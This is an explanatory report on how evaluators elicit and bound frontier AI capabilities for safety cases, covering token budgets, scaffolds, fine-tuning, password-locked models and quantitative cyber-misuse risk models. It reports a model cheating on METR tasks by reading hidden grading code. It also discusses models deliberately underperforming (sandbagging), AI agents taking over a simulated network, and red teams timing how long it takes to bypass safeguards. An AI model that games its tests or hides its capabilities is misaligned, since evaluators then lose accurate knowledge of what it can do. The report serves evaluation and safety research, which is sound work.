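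AISI's newest cyber test shows how quickly a generous token cap can become too small. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. Under the 50-million-token limit that AISI used in March, at least half of that model's successful runs would have failed.

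The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI expects that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve them. But the network was easier to attack than a real one with the same defences would be. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without the steps this should have required. The results may well be a lower bound on what the models can do and still overstate the danger to a company with a competent security team.

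### What a plateau shows

More compute does not help on every test. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. A model giving medical advice has no comparable way to check whether the advice is good. If this explanation is right, a developer can defend a modest budget more easily in a test of written advice than in a test of hacking.

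The HealthBench result is weaker than it appears from the figures because the models almost never used all of their ten million tokens. The test software ended an attempt once three answers in a row meant the same thing, and over 99% of HealthBench attempts ended that way. The curve is flat mainly because the models began to repeat themselves. Nobody knows what they would have done with the remaining tokens if a scaffold had pushed them towards new ideas.

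The same models' success rate on HealthBench also rose from 50% to 78% when McFadyen and colleagues divided the total token budget among ten separate attempts and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This somewhat overstates the models' capability, since a real user would have to recognise the best of the ten answers. *The Capability Frontier* addresses the problem more generally, correcting both for the underestimate that comes from a single run and for the overestimate that comes from taking the best of several noisy runs.

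McFadyen and colleagues suggest that scores may have plateaued because the models lack the medical knowledge, the AI grader cannot register further improvement, or the scaffold suits the task badly. Only a lack of knowledge would support an inability argument, but the curve would look the same in all three cases. Plateaus were similarly ambiguous on The Last Ones, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off within the tested range. Sonnet was stuck, while Mythos had already completed most of the 32 steps.

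A plateau on a single task may also be temporary. *EdgeBench* (2026) let models work on each of 134 tasks for 12 hours at a time and recorded every result they submitted. Scores on individual tasks often stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped, although the average across tasks rose smoothly. Testers who stopped during a flat stretch could have concluded that a model couldn't do something it would have done a few hours later. Averages over many tasks are more dependable, but a safety case may depend on whether a model can do one dangerous task.

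There is still good evidence that the returns to one long attempt eventually decline. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents that continue a single attempt with agents that repeatedly start again. On its rating scale, which resembles chess ratings, starting again gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents at first gained more than that from continuing, but at the largest budgets all of them gained less. An attacker who reached a plateau would therefore do better to abandon the attempt and start a new one. Testers who want to treat a plateau as a limit on capability should check that fresh attempts don't help either.

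Testing at such budgets is expensive when there are many tasks and several attempts at each, so evaluators would like to predict the results from shorter runs. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the tokens a model needs for a given task fall within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. The overall curve looks smooth because the range differs between tasks, so each increase in budget lets the model solve a few more. With 20 runs cut off at one million tokens, they could tell successive generations of models apart. But they could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and an inability argument is a prediction that certain tasks will stay unsolved.

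AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped rising with compute. This would give developers a reason for stopping at a particular budget, but they would still have to defend the scaffold and tools they used.

### The scoring rule

Testers must also decide what counts as success. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any answer it submitted during an attempt was correct, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25 percentage points when it was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it wasn't. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but not for someone who asks an expert question because they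 don't know the answer.

Cheating can affect the score much more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the grading tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways from the same attempts.

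| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three robust. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which the attempts don't establish. Counting them as successes credits the model with days of software work that it avoided doing. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most.

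METR's usual rule of giving models no credit for cheating is sensible for a public ranking, but in an inability argument it errs in the dangerous direction, because it can make a model look weaker than it is. A cheating attempt may well be what METR's own elicitation guidelines call a spurious failure, which testers should fix and rerun. METR believes that how prompts and instructions are worded can influence how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might produce more attempts without cheating to score. A model that can find and exploit flaws in its test environment has also shown some hacking skill, even if its time horizon doesn't reflect it.

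Despite the wide range, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this judgement on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may be right, but the horizon measurement contributed little to it. If the trend's slope depends on the budget that testers allow, as it does in AISI's cyber data, the trend is also less independent than it seems. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

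Even without cheating, the choice of tasks can shift an estimate considerably. When METR re-evaluated the same models with a larger task set and new test infrastructure in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

METR changed its tasks again in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update, which covers public models and the abilities that could speed up AI research. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical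 arguments less well than people did. When METR's researchers grade the work, models can't exploit an automatic test suite, but the result depends on what those researchers consider useful.

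## Prompting, tools and fine-tuning, and when they give an upper bound

A larger token budget gives a model more time but doesn't change its instructions, tools or training. Testers can also rewrite the prompt, build a better scaffold, train the model not to refuse, or fine-tune it on the task itself. Any of these can raise the score, but the developer still needs a separate argument to treat the new score as an upper bound.

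### Prompts

Rewriting the prompt takes the fewest resources and needs no access to the model's weights. It can reveal an ability that the model failed to show because the instructions were ambiguous or the format was unfamiliar.

The effects of prompting can be hard to predict. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a range of system prompts, including Bible verses, in which some apparently irrelevant prompts raised scores. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the best prompt for one model may be a poor choice for another.

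Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the capability, such as one containing a French–English dictionary when the task is to translate French words, doesn't count. Under this definition, prompting alone can't show that a capability is absent, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt.

Testers can also overestimate a model by tuning the prompt to the quirks of particular questions. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. Testers explore with two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the total, and keep the other 20–30% for the final score. In an inability argument, this mistake is less dangerous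 than weak elicitation because it overstates what the model can do rather than understating it. When tasks are scarce, the split leaves few for the final score. A developer with ten expensive tasks would have only two or three.

### Scaffolds and tools

Scaffolds take more engineering than prompts, but they can reveal what a model does with a command line, a web browser or a way to check its answers. The gains can be large. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-4o's score on software problems ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a wider gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

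For newer models, the survey found smaller differences between public scaffolds and the developers' own. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.6% with a public scaffold and 80.9% in the developer's reported result, and the corresponding scores for Gemini 3 Pro were 74.2% and 76.2%. Scaffolds may still matter, because the newer comparisons are between two good scaffolds, and a model that already solves about 80% of the problems has little room to improve.

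The best scaffold also varies from problem to problem. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading public scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 software issues. The best one solved 147, but the five together solved 184. Some of the extra 37 may be due to luck, because using five scaffolds also gave the model five attempts. Even so, a tester who used only the best scaffold would have missed a fifth of the issues the model solved with at least one scaffold.

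A more elaborate scaffold can even hide capability. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with very large amounts of information, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse with Anthropic's agent scaffold than without it. The scaffold encouraged the model to delegate work to subagents, but the model sometimes failed to give them the tools they needed. When that happened, it had to restart with less room in its memory, and it eventually made up some of the details it was supposed to look up. Testers therefore can't assume that the developer's scaffold is the strongest one.

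### Training without refusals and training on the task

When a model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow even harmful instructions. They can use the same version for many different tests instead of training a new one for each.

A helpful-only model may still perform below its ability for other reasons. Redwood Research suggests that it might keep some aversion to harmful tasks, or might imitate what a person would write instead of working out the best way to do the task. Removing refusals from a finished model can also damage it. When Taylor and colleagues tried this, refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most other tests fell too. They note that earlier studies had more success, often with training examples that were much closer to the tests. A developer using a helpful-only model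 should at least check that it does as well on harmless tasks as the version it plans to release.

Fine-tuning a model on the task itself can bring out abilities that no prompt has revealed. It requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, and either good examples of the task or a reliable way to grade attempts.

OpenAI used fine-tuning to test gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, before releasing its weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it on biological threat tasks with web browsing and on capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" capability level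 in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model did not reach "High" even after this training.

This is much stronger evidence than a low score from an unmodified model, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. Poor elicitation of o3 would not undermine the comparison, since it would only have made o3's score easier for gpt-oss to exceed. But an error in the "High" threshold would affect both models.

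Fine-tuning has limits too. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure what a model would gain from tools or scaffolds, or from a very large training run that teaches it new abilities. It can also teach a model to pass a particular test without learning the general skill the test is meant to measure. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned several models on a single winning game of noughts and crosses, and most then won nearly every game. The opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves they had seen.

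### The argument for an upper bound

Redwood Research's argument replaces each untrusted person or model with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. For human attackers, the stand-in is a red team, such as the 100 contractors described earlier. It is harder to determine whether the model might show an ability in deployment that it did not show in testing. Redwood analyses this question for a deployment in which neither the model nor its surroundings change.

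If the developer only prompts a helpful-only model, the argument has three premises:

- The developer has listed the plausible reasons why the model might underperform in the test.
- Helpful-only training removes most of them.
- Any that remain are unlikely.

Training can remove a cause of underperformance only if the cause also appears during training. An aversion to harm probably would appear, as long as the developer includes some dangerous tasks. A model might also deliberately underperform on a few important tests, so the developer would need either separate evidence that this is unlikely or to fine-tune the model on the tasks in those tests.

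The argument for fine-tuning has different premises:

- A model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks.
- The training penalises underperformance.
- Training removes whatever underperformance it penalises.

When there are few tasks, it is hard to guarantee that the training and test tasks are similar. Redwood imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, that task has an even chance of ending up in the test set, where training may never affect it. Developers may also make the two sets different on purpose, so that training doesn't teach the skill they want to measure. But the more the sets differ, the less reason developers have to expect that training on one will improve performance on the other.

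Whether training penalises underperformance depends on the demonstrations. If the model can do better than the people providing examples, copying them may lower its score. Even a model that is weaker than people overall may do best with methods they don't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might lose that advantage. People can partly compensate by spending a week demonstrating something an AI does in five minutes.

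Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but the graders must be able to recognise good work. The model also has to try a good strategy before training can reward it. In a task with a huge number of possible strategies, the model may never try the best one.

Even a good training signal may not be enough. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so the developer may run out before the model learns to use its full ability. Training might also fail to converge. Redwood's example is a model that learns during a task by updating an internal memory. Such a model might learn effectively over a month because it practised learning over days, but training it directly on month-long tasks might not work, so the developer couldn't train the ability it wanted to measure. This is mainly a concern about possible future designs.

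Small errors can matter too. If a model underperforms on one task in a hundred, fixing this would barely change its average training score, so training may not fix it. A safety case that depends on the model failing all hundred tasks would then be wrong.

Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question and considers experiments the strongest evidence on it. Theoretical assurances such as i.i.d. sampling are of limited use when a developer has only a few tasks.

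### Experiments with a known answer

Testers of a real model rarely find out what they missed. Researchers can get around this by hiding a capability themselves and seeing whether elicitation recovers it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this in 2024 with "password-locked" models. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password. If $S_{\text{locked}}$ is the score without the password, $S_{\text{unlocked}}$ the score with it, and $S_{\text{elicited}}$ the score after elicitation, the fraction recovered is

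$$r = \frac{S_{\text{elicited}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{unlocked}} - S_{\text{locked}}}.$$

Fine-tuning worked well when the demonstrations were good. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information.

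When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked models surpassed Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, no matter how many examples they were trained on. They argue that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. Both results support Redwood's concerns about demonstrations and exploration.

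*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several techniques for recovering hidden capabilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning worked in that study, but activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it runs, did not. For code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

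Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, then tested elicitation on two locked models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task fully recovered the hidden performance of both. One model underperformed on many tests, and training it on one test usually improved its scores on the others. The other model underperformed only on hacking exercises, and training it on other subjects made almost no difference to its hacking score. Greenblatt and colleagues had found much better transfer between subjects. Because these results differ, developers shouldn't count on transfer.

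The password raised the score of the model with hidden hacking ability by 13 percentage points, but one demonstration raised it by about 35. That makes $r$ about 2.7, so the score with the password was not an upper bound. Models with nothing hidden sometimes gained about 10 points from the same kind of training. This extra gain makes it hard to tell how much capability was hidden, but for an inability argument it is safer than recovering too little.

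Le and colleagues returned to activation steering in August 2026. Their method compares a model's internal activity when it performs well and when it performs badly. This gives a direction $v$, of length one, along which the two differ, and a typical value $t^{\star}$ along that direction when the model performs well. The method changes the model's activity $h$ to

$$h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{\star}v,$$

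which removes the current value along $v$ and replaces it with $t^{\star}$. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance in eleven locked models, matching fine-tuning without changing any weights.

In one model, accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the value about 60% of the way to its target, and then rose sharply. At half strength, the method would have seemed not to work.

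The method needs examples of the same model performing well and badly. These can come from a harmless subject, because a direction found using school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects. But a direction that worked for one way of hiding a capability did not work for another. The method also failed on "circuit-broken" models, whose training disrupts their internal activity each time they produce a word. So a tester who doesn't know why a model is underperforming can't rely on the method.

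In all of these experiments, researchers hid the capabilities on purpose, and Greenblatt et al. and Taylor et al. warn that naturally hidden capabilities could be harder to elicit. In a small experiment by Greenblatt et al., models with a lock built in from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. Redwood also points out that researchers can only check whether elicitation recovers performance they have already seen, and better locks can't remove that limit. The experiments are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning recovers known capabilities, but they can't show that a model has no other hidden capabilities.

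### Matching the effort to the attacker

Like Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* relates the elicitation effort to the attackers' skills, knowledge and resources. Attackers differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much subject expertise they have for writing good prompts and judging the answers, and how much computation they can afford. Under the protocol, testers should also set a baseline, run a pilot study and report both successful and failed attempts. A reviewer can then compare what the testers tried with what an attacker might try.

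*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) gives the attacker a budget of eight hours on an H100, a chip used in AI data centres, to use for improving the agent beforehand or running it for longer. The basic agent had an average success rate of 58% on a set of hacking exercises, and this budget raised the rate significantly. Renting the chip for eight hours would cost tens of dollars, which even the non-expert in the cyber template could afford.

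That attacker might not know how to use the chip, but AI could increasingly help with this too. *PostTrainBench* (2026) had AI agents train other models without human help. In March 2026, the resulting models still scored far below the official versions, which averaged 51.1% across the tests. A non-expert who delegated fine-tuning to one of these agents would probably have gained little. Stronger agents could change that, so testers can't assume that such an attacker will remain unable to fine-tune a model.

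Attackers who use a model through an online service can change prompts and scaffolds, but they can fine-tune the model only if the developer allows it or they steal the weights. If the weights are public, anyone with enough skill can fine-tune the model. The same model therefore needs more thorough elicitation before an open release than before a release through a controlled service.

### Improvements after release

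Even well-matched elicitation can become outdated when someone finds a better technique. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements from tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several answers and generating better training data. To compare them, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. If $P(C)$ is the performance of a model trained with compute $C$, and an improvement raises performance to $P(C^{\star})$, its compute-equivalent gain is

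$$\frac{C^{\star}}{C}.$$

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the techniques it reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates are a useful historical record, but they came from a review of existing results in which different techniques helped with different tasks, so multiplying the gains together would be a mistake. Developers have also since built many of these techniques into their products, so an attacker can't gain from all of them again.

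Newer measurements mostly compare scaffolds on particular benchmarks. The gap was 29 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only two to four points for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that the remaining gain depends heavily on how much elicitation work has already been done. These measurements don't give developers a general figure to add to a test score.

A new technique can change the result for an old model. Le and colleagues applied their activation steering method to the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two Mistral models, but only 44% in a Gemma model. Steering had failed on these same models in the 2025 study, so a tester who then ruled it out as useful to attackers would have been proved wrong about a year later.

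No red team can anticipate everything that the machine learning community might discover. Redwood recommends repeating the tests as methods improve, which works for a fixed period if the developer keeps the weights secure and can respond to a bad result. Red teams and attackers can both use published techniques, so regular testing can keep up with unsophisticated groups. After an open release, however, the developer can't take the weights back from people who have downloaded them. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss was a demanding test in August 2025, but if the company repeated it with newer methods, it could only learn how dangerous the model had become.

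## Sensitivity analysis with a quantitative risk model

A developer that cannot measure its elicitation gap can still work out how much the gap would matter. It needs a risk model with capability as an input, so that it can vary the capability and see how the estimated harm changes. Few such models exist for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that risk analysis has a large literature in other fields but that its application to frontier AI is still limited.

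### How engineers vary the inputs

Imagine a reactor that loses cooling only if its main pump breaks and its backup pump then fails to start. (The numbers are invented.) The main pump breaks once a century, the backup fails one time in 1,000, and a loss of cooling has a 5% chance of killing a member of the public. The yearly risk of a death is

$$0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-7},$$

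or one in two million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite British nuclear limits under which a yearly risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". The imaginary reactor is on the right side of the lower limit by a factor of two.

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. For example, if the backup pump fails one time in 200, the risk rises fivefold and is no longer broadly acceptable. This method is easy to follow and shows which single errors would change the verdict, but it misses errors that occur together.

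Engineers therefore also test combined scenarios. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood disables both pumps. This adds $0.001 \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ to the yearly risk, a hundred times the original estimate. Engineers would not have found this problem by making small changes to either pump's failure rate, because the original calculation treated the two failures as unrelated.

A third method gives every input a probability distribution, draws a value for each one, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. This is called Monte Carlo simulation. It shows how uncertain the result is, and analysts can also use it to find out which input contributes most to the uncertainty. If $Y$ is the result and $X_i$ is one of the inputs, a common measure is

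$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the average result moves as $X_i$ changes and the other inputs vary freely. If $S_i$ is 0.6, learning the true value of that input would remove 60% of the result's variance on average. $S_i$ depends on the distributions the analysts chose, so too narrow a distribution will make an important input look minor.

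Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks in its *Safety Assessment Principles* for studies of how far an analysis depends on its assumptions, data and methods of calculation. It also asks designers to avoid cliff edges, where an event slightly worse than they planned for has disproportionately worse consequences. The flood has a cliff edge if the reactor has a five-metre flood wall, because water at 4.9 metres does nothing and water at 5.1 metres disables both pumps. An analyst who tried only 4.5 and 4.9 metres would conclude that the height of the flood hardly matters.

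### A ransomware model

The nearest AI equivalent comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that studies AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber misuse, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each one calculates

$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

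One model covers criminal groups of about ten people who use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and cause about $0.8 million of damage per success, for a total of $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine uncertain steps, including getting into the network (60%), running malicious code (50%) and moving to other machines (65%).

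Murray and colleagues also publish ranges for several of these inputs. Changing one input at a time across its range, and scaling the $102 million accordingly, gives the following results.

| Input | Range | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.3m to $1.5m | $58m to $209m |
| Average ransom per attack | $50,000 to $400,000 | $88m to $132m |
| Moving to other machines | 50% to 80% | $79m to $126m |
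| Encrypting the victim's data | 60% to 90% | $77m to $115m |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 80% to 100% | $91m to $114m |
| Collecting data to steal | 75% to 95% | $85m to $108m |

Of the six inputs, recovery cost affects the total most. Its range reflects large year-to-year swings in victims' costs before AI is considered, although more capable AI can also raise the cost in the risk model. The total is $19 million with all six inputs at their low ends and $388 million with all six at their high ends. Independent errors would rarely all fall at the same extreme, so Murray and colleagues sample from distributions instead of combining worst cases.

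A better AI model could help with many steps of an attack at once, so an error in assumed capability can affect many of the risk model's estimates together. Suppose the better model raises the chance of success at each of the nine steps by a tenth, so that 50% becomes 55%. Any one of these changes alone would add about $10 million to an annual harm of about $100 million. Together they multiply the harm by $1.1^9$, or about 2.4, and bring it to roughly $240 million. An analysis that varies one step at a time would therefore badly understate the effect of an error in capability.

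### From a benchmark score to an estimate of harm

Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks to connect the model to AI. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The capability input is the hardest task the AI system can do on a list ranked by difficulty. For each task on the list, experts estimated every part of the risk model, assuming attackers had a system that could do that task.

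SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each input, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. The ransomware model alone needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight risk models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Each run of the simulation uses a single expert's estimates, so a pessimist's guesses for different inputs stay together.

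Converting a benchmark score into the risk model's capability input requires some ad hoc choices. BountyBench has no reliable difficulty ranking, so Murray and colleagues used a method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which combines four rankings made by a language model. The best system with published results, OpenAI's Codex running o3, had solved five of the 47 tasks. From easiest to hardest, these ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, which adds up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would bring the total to 120. Murray and colleagues therefore assumed that the system could do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

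This makes the capability input jump between levels. In the version with estimates from the language model, solving one more task ranked 23rd or harder would have moved Codex up a level. Reaching the level after that would have taken at least nine more tasks. A small elicitation error can therefore change the result or have no effect, depending on where the score falls. The jumps come from the choice of tasks and are not evidence about real attackers.

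Murray and colleagues checked their Cybench conversion by doing it three ways. All three gave the same task for the version based on human estimates. For the version based on the language model, two gave a task that took the fastest human team 43 minutes, and the third gave one that took 11 minutes. The paper calls the results almost perfectly consistent. That consistency is only in how a given score is interpreted, and an under-elicited score would have skewed all three results equally.

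The published BountyBench score counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which overstated what Codex could do reliably. But the leaderboard had no results for newer systems, and Murray and colleagues think this gap probably led them to underestimate the risk.

### What the published results leave out

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher from attackers with the best AI of October 2025 than from attackers without AI. Estimated harm was higher still for a system that could do every benchmark task. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the 2025 capability level is now well out of date. Their analysis of which inputs matter is more useful, though it addresses a narrower question than a safety case must.

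They first ask how much each of the four main factors contributes to the increase in harm. For this they use Shapley values, a method of dividing a total fairly among the things that jointly produced it. Because the factors multiply, the calculation reduces to the logarithm of each factor's growth,

$$\phi_i = \ln\frac{U_i}{B_i},$$

where $B_i$ is the average value without AI and $U_i$ the average with it. No factor dominates across all the scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor.

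The contribution to uncertainty is a separate matter, because a factor can grow a great deal by an amount that everyone agrees on. To measure it, Murray and colleagues use Borgonovo's delta,

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\int \big|f_Y(y) - f_{Y \mid X_i}(y)\big|\,dy\right].$$

Delta compares the whole distribution of harm before and after someone learns the value of input $X_i$. It is zero if learning the value doesn't change the distribution. This measure suits estimates of cyber damage, where a few enormous losses can dominate the variance. All four factors contributed similarly, and knowing any one of them would have left much of the uncertainty in place.

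Murray and colleagues compare three levels of capability, but they fix the benchmark score before each simulation, so neither analysis shows how an elicitation error would affect the results. They point out that their model can also take a distribution over benchmark scores. A developer writing an inability argument would learn more from that version.

The published estimates give a rough answer for ransomware against smaller companies. Using the language model's figures, the most likely number of criminal groups is about 12 with the AI of 2025 (range 4 to 58) and 18 with a system that can do every task (range 5 to 64). The uncertainty at either capability level is much larger than the difference between the levels, so on these figures, better police intelligence would improve the estimate more than better elicitation would.

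The human experts might have reached a different conclusion. For the same scenario, they estimated a much larger increase in total harm from AI than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The language model's probability estimates were always within 15% of the experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. A ranking of inputs can therefore depend on the source of the estimates.

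The simulations also produced the odd result that AI at the 2025 level appeared to reduce the harm from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies. The language model's rationale was that clumsy AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, which is at least possible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline. When a distribution has a long upper tail, cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. Part of the apparent benefit of AI was therefore an artefact of overconfident estimates.

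### Adding safeguards

The SaferAI models assume that attackers can use all of the AI system's capabilities. Murray and colleagues say that they could represent safeguards with one more multiplier, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they left it out because determined attackers can currently bypass most safeguards.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, model safeguards as a cost in time. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts, $D$ the damage from a success, $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of how long novices are willing to keep trying. The risk is

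$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates this for a world without the AI system and for a world with the protected system, and the difference is the uplift. Experts estimate most of the inputs, but the success curve for an unprotected system, $p_{\text{pre}}$, also uses results from dangerous capability tests. Under-elicitation in those tests therefore affects the model through $p_{\text{pre}}$.

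Safeguards shift that curve. If a novice makes $Q$ requests per unit of time, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ with an unprotected system. Getting round the safeguards for those requests takes a further $E(r)$, which a red team measures by trying to do it. The curve for the protected system therefore satisfies

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

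An invented example shows why changing the capability input alone is risky. A novice needs ten weeks with an unprotected system to have a real chance of success, and six more weeks to get round the safeguards. The number of novices still trying halves every four weeks, so one in 16 lasts the full 16 weeks. If the testers under-elicited the system and a novice needs only five weeks instead of ten, but the safeguards still add six, the total is 11 weeks. About 15% of novices last that long, which makes the risk 2.4 times as high.

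But five weeks of work at the same pace also means half as many requests. If the time needed to get around the safeguards is proportional to the number of requests, that time falls to three weeks. The total is then eight weeks, which a quarter of the novices persist through, and the risk is four times as high. The same elicitation error has made the AI system more useful and shortened the delay from its safeguards, even though the safeguards themselves have not changed.

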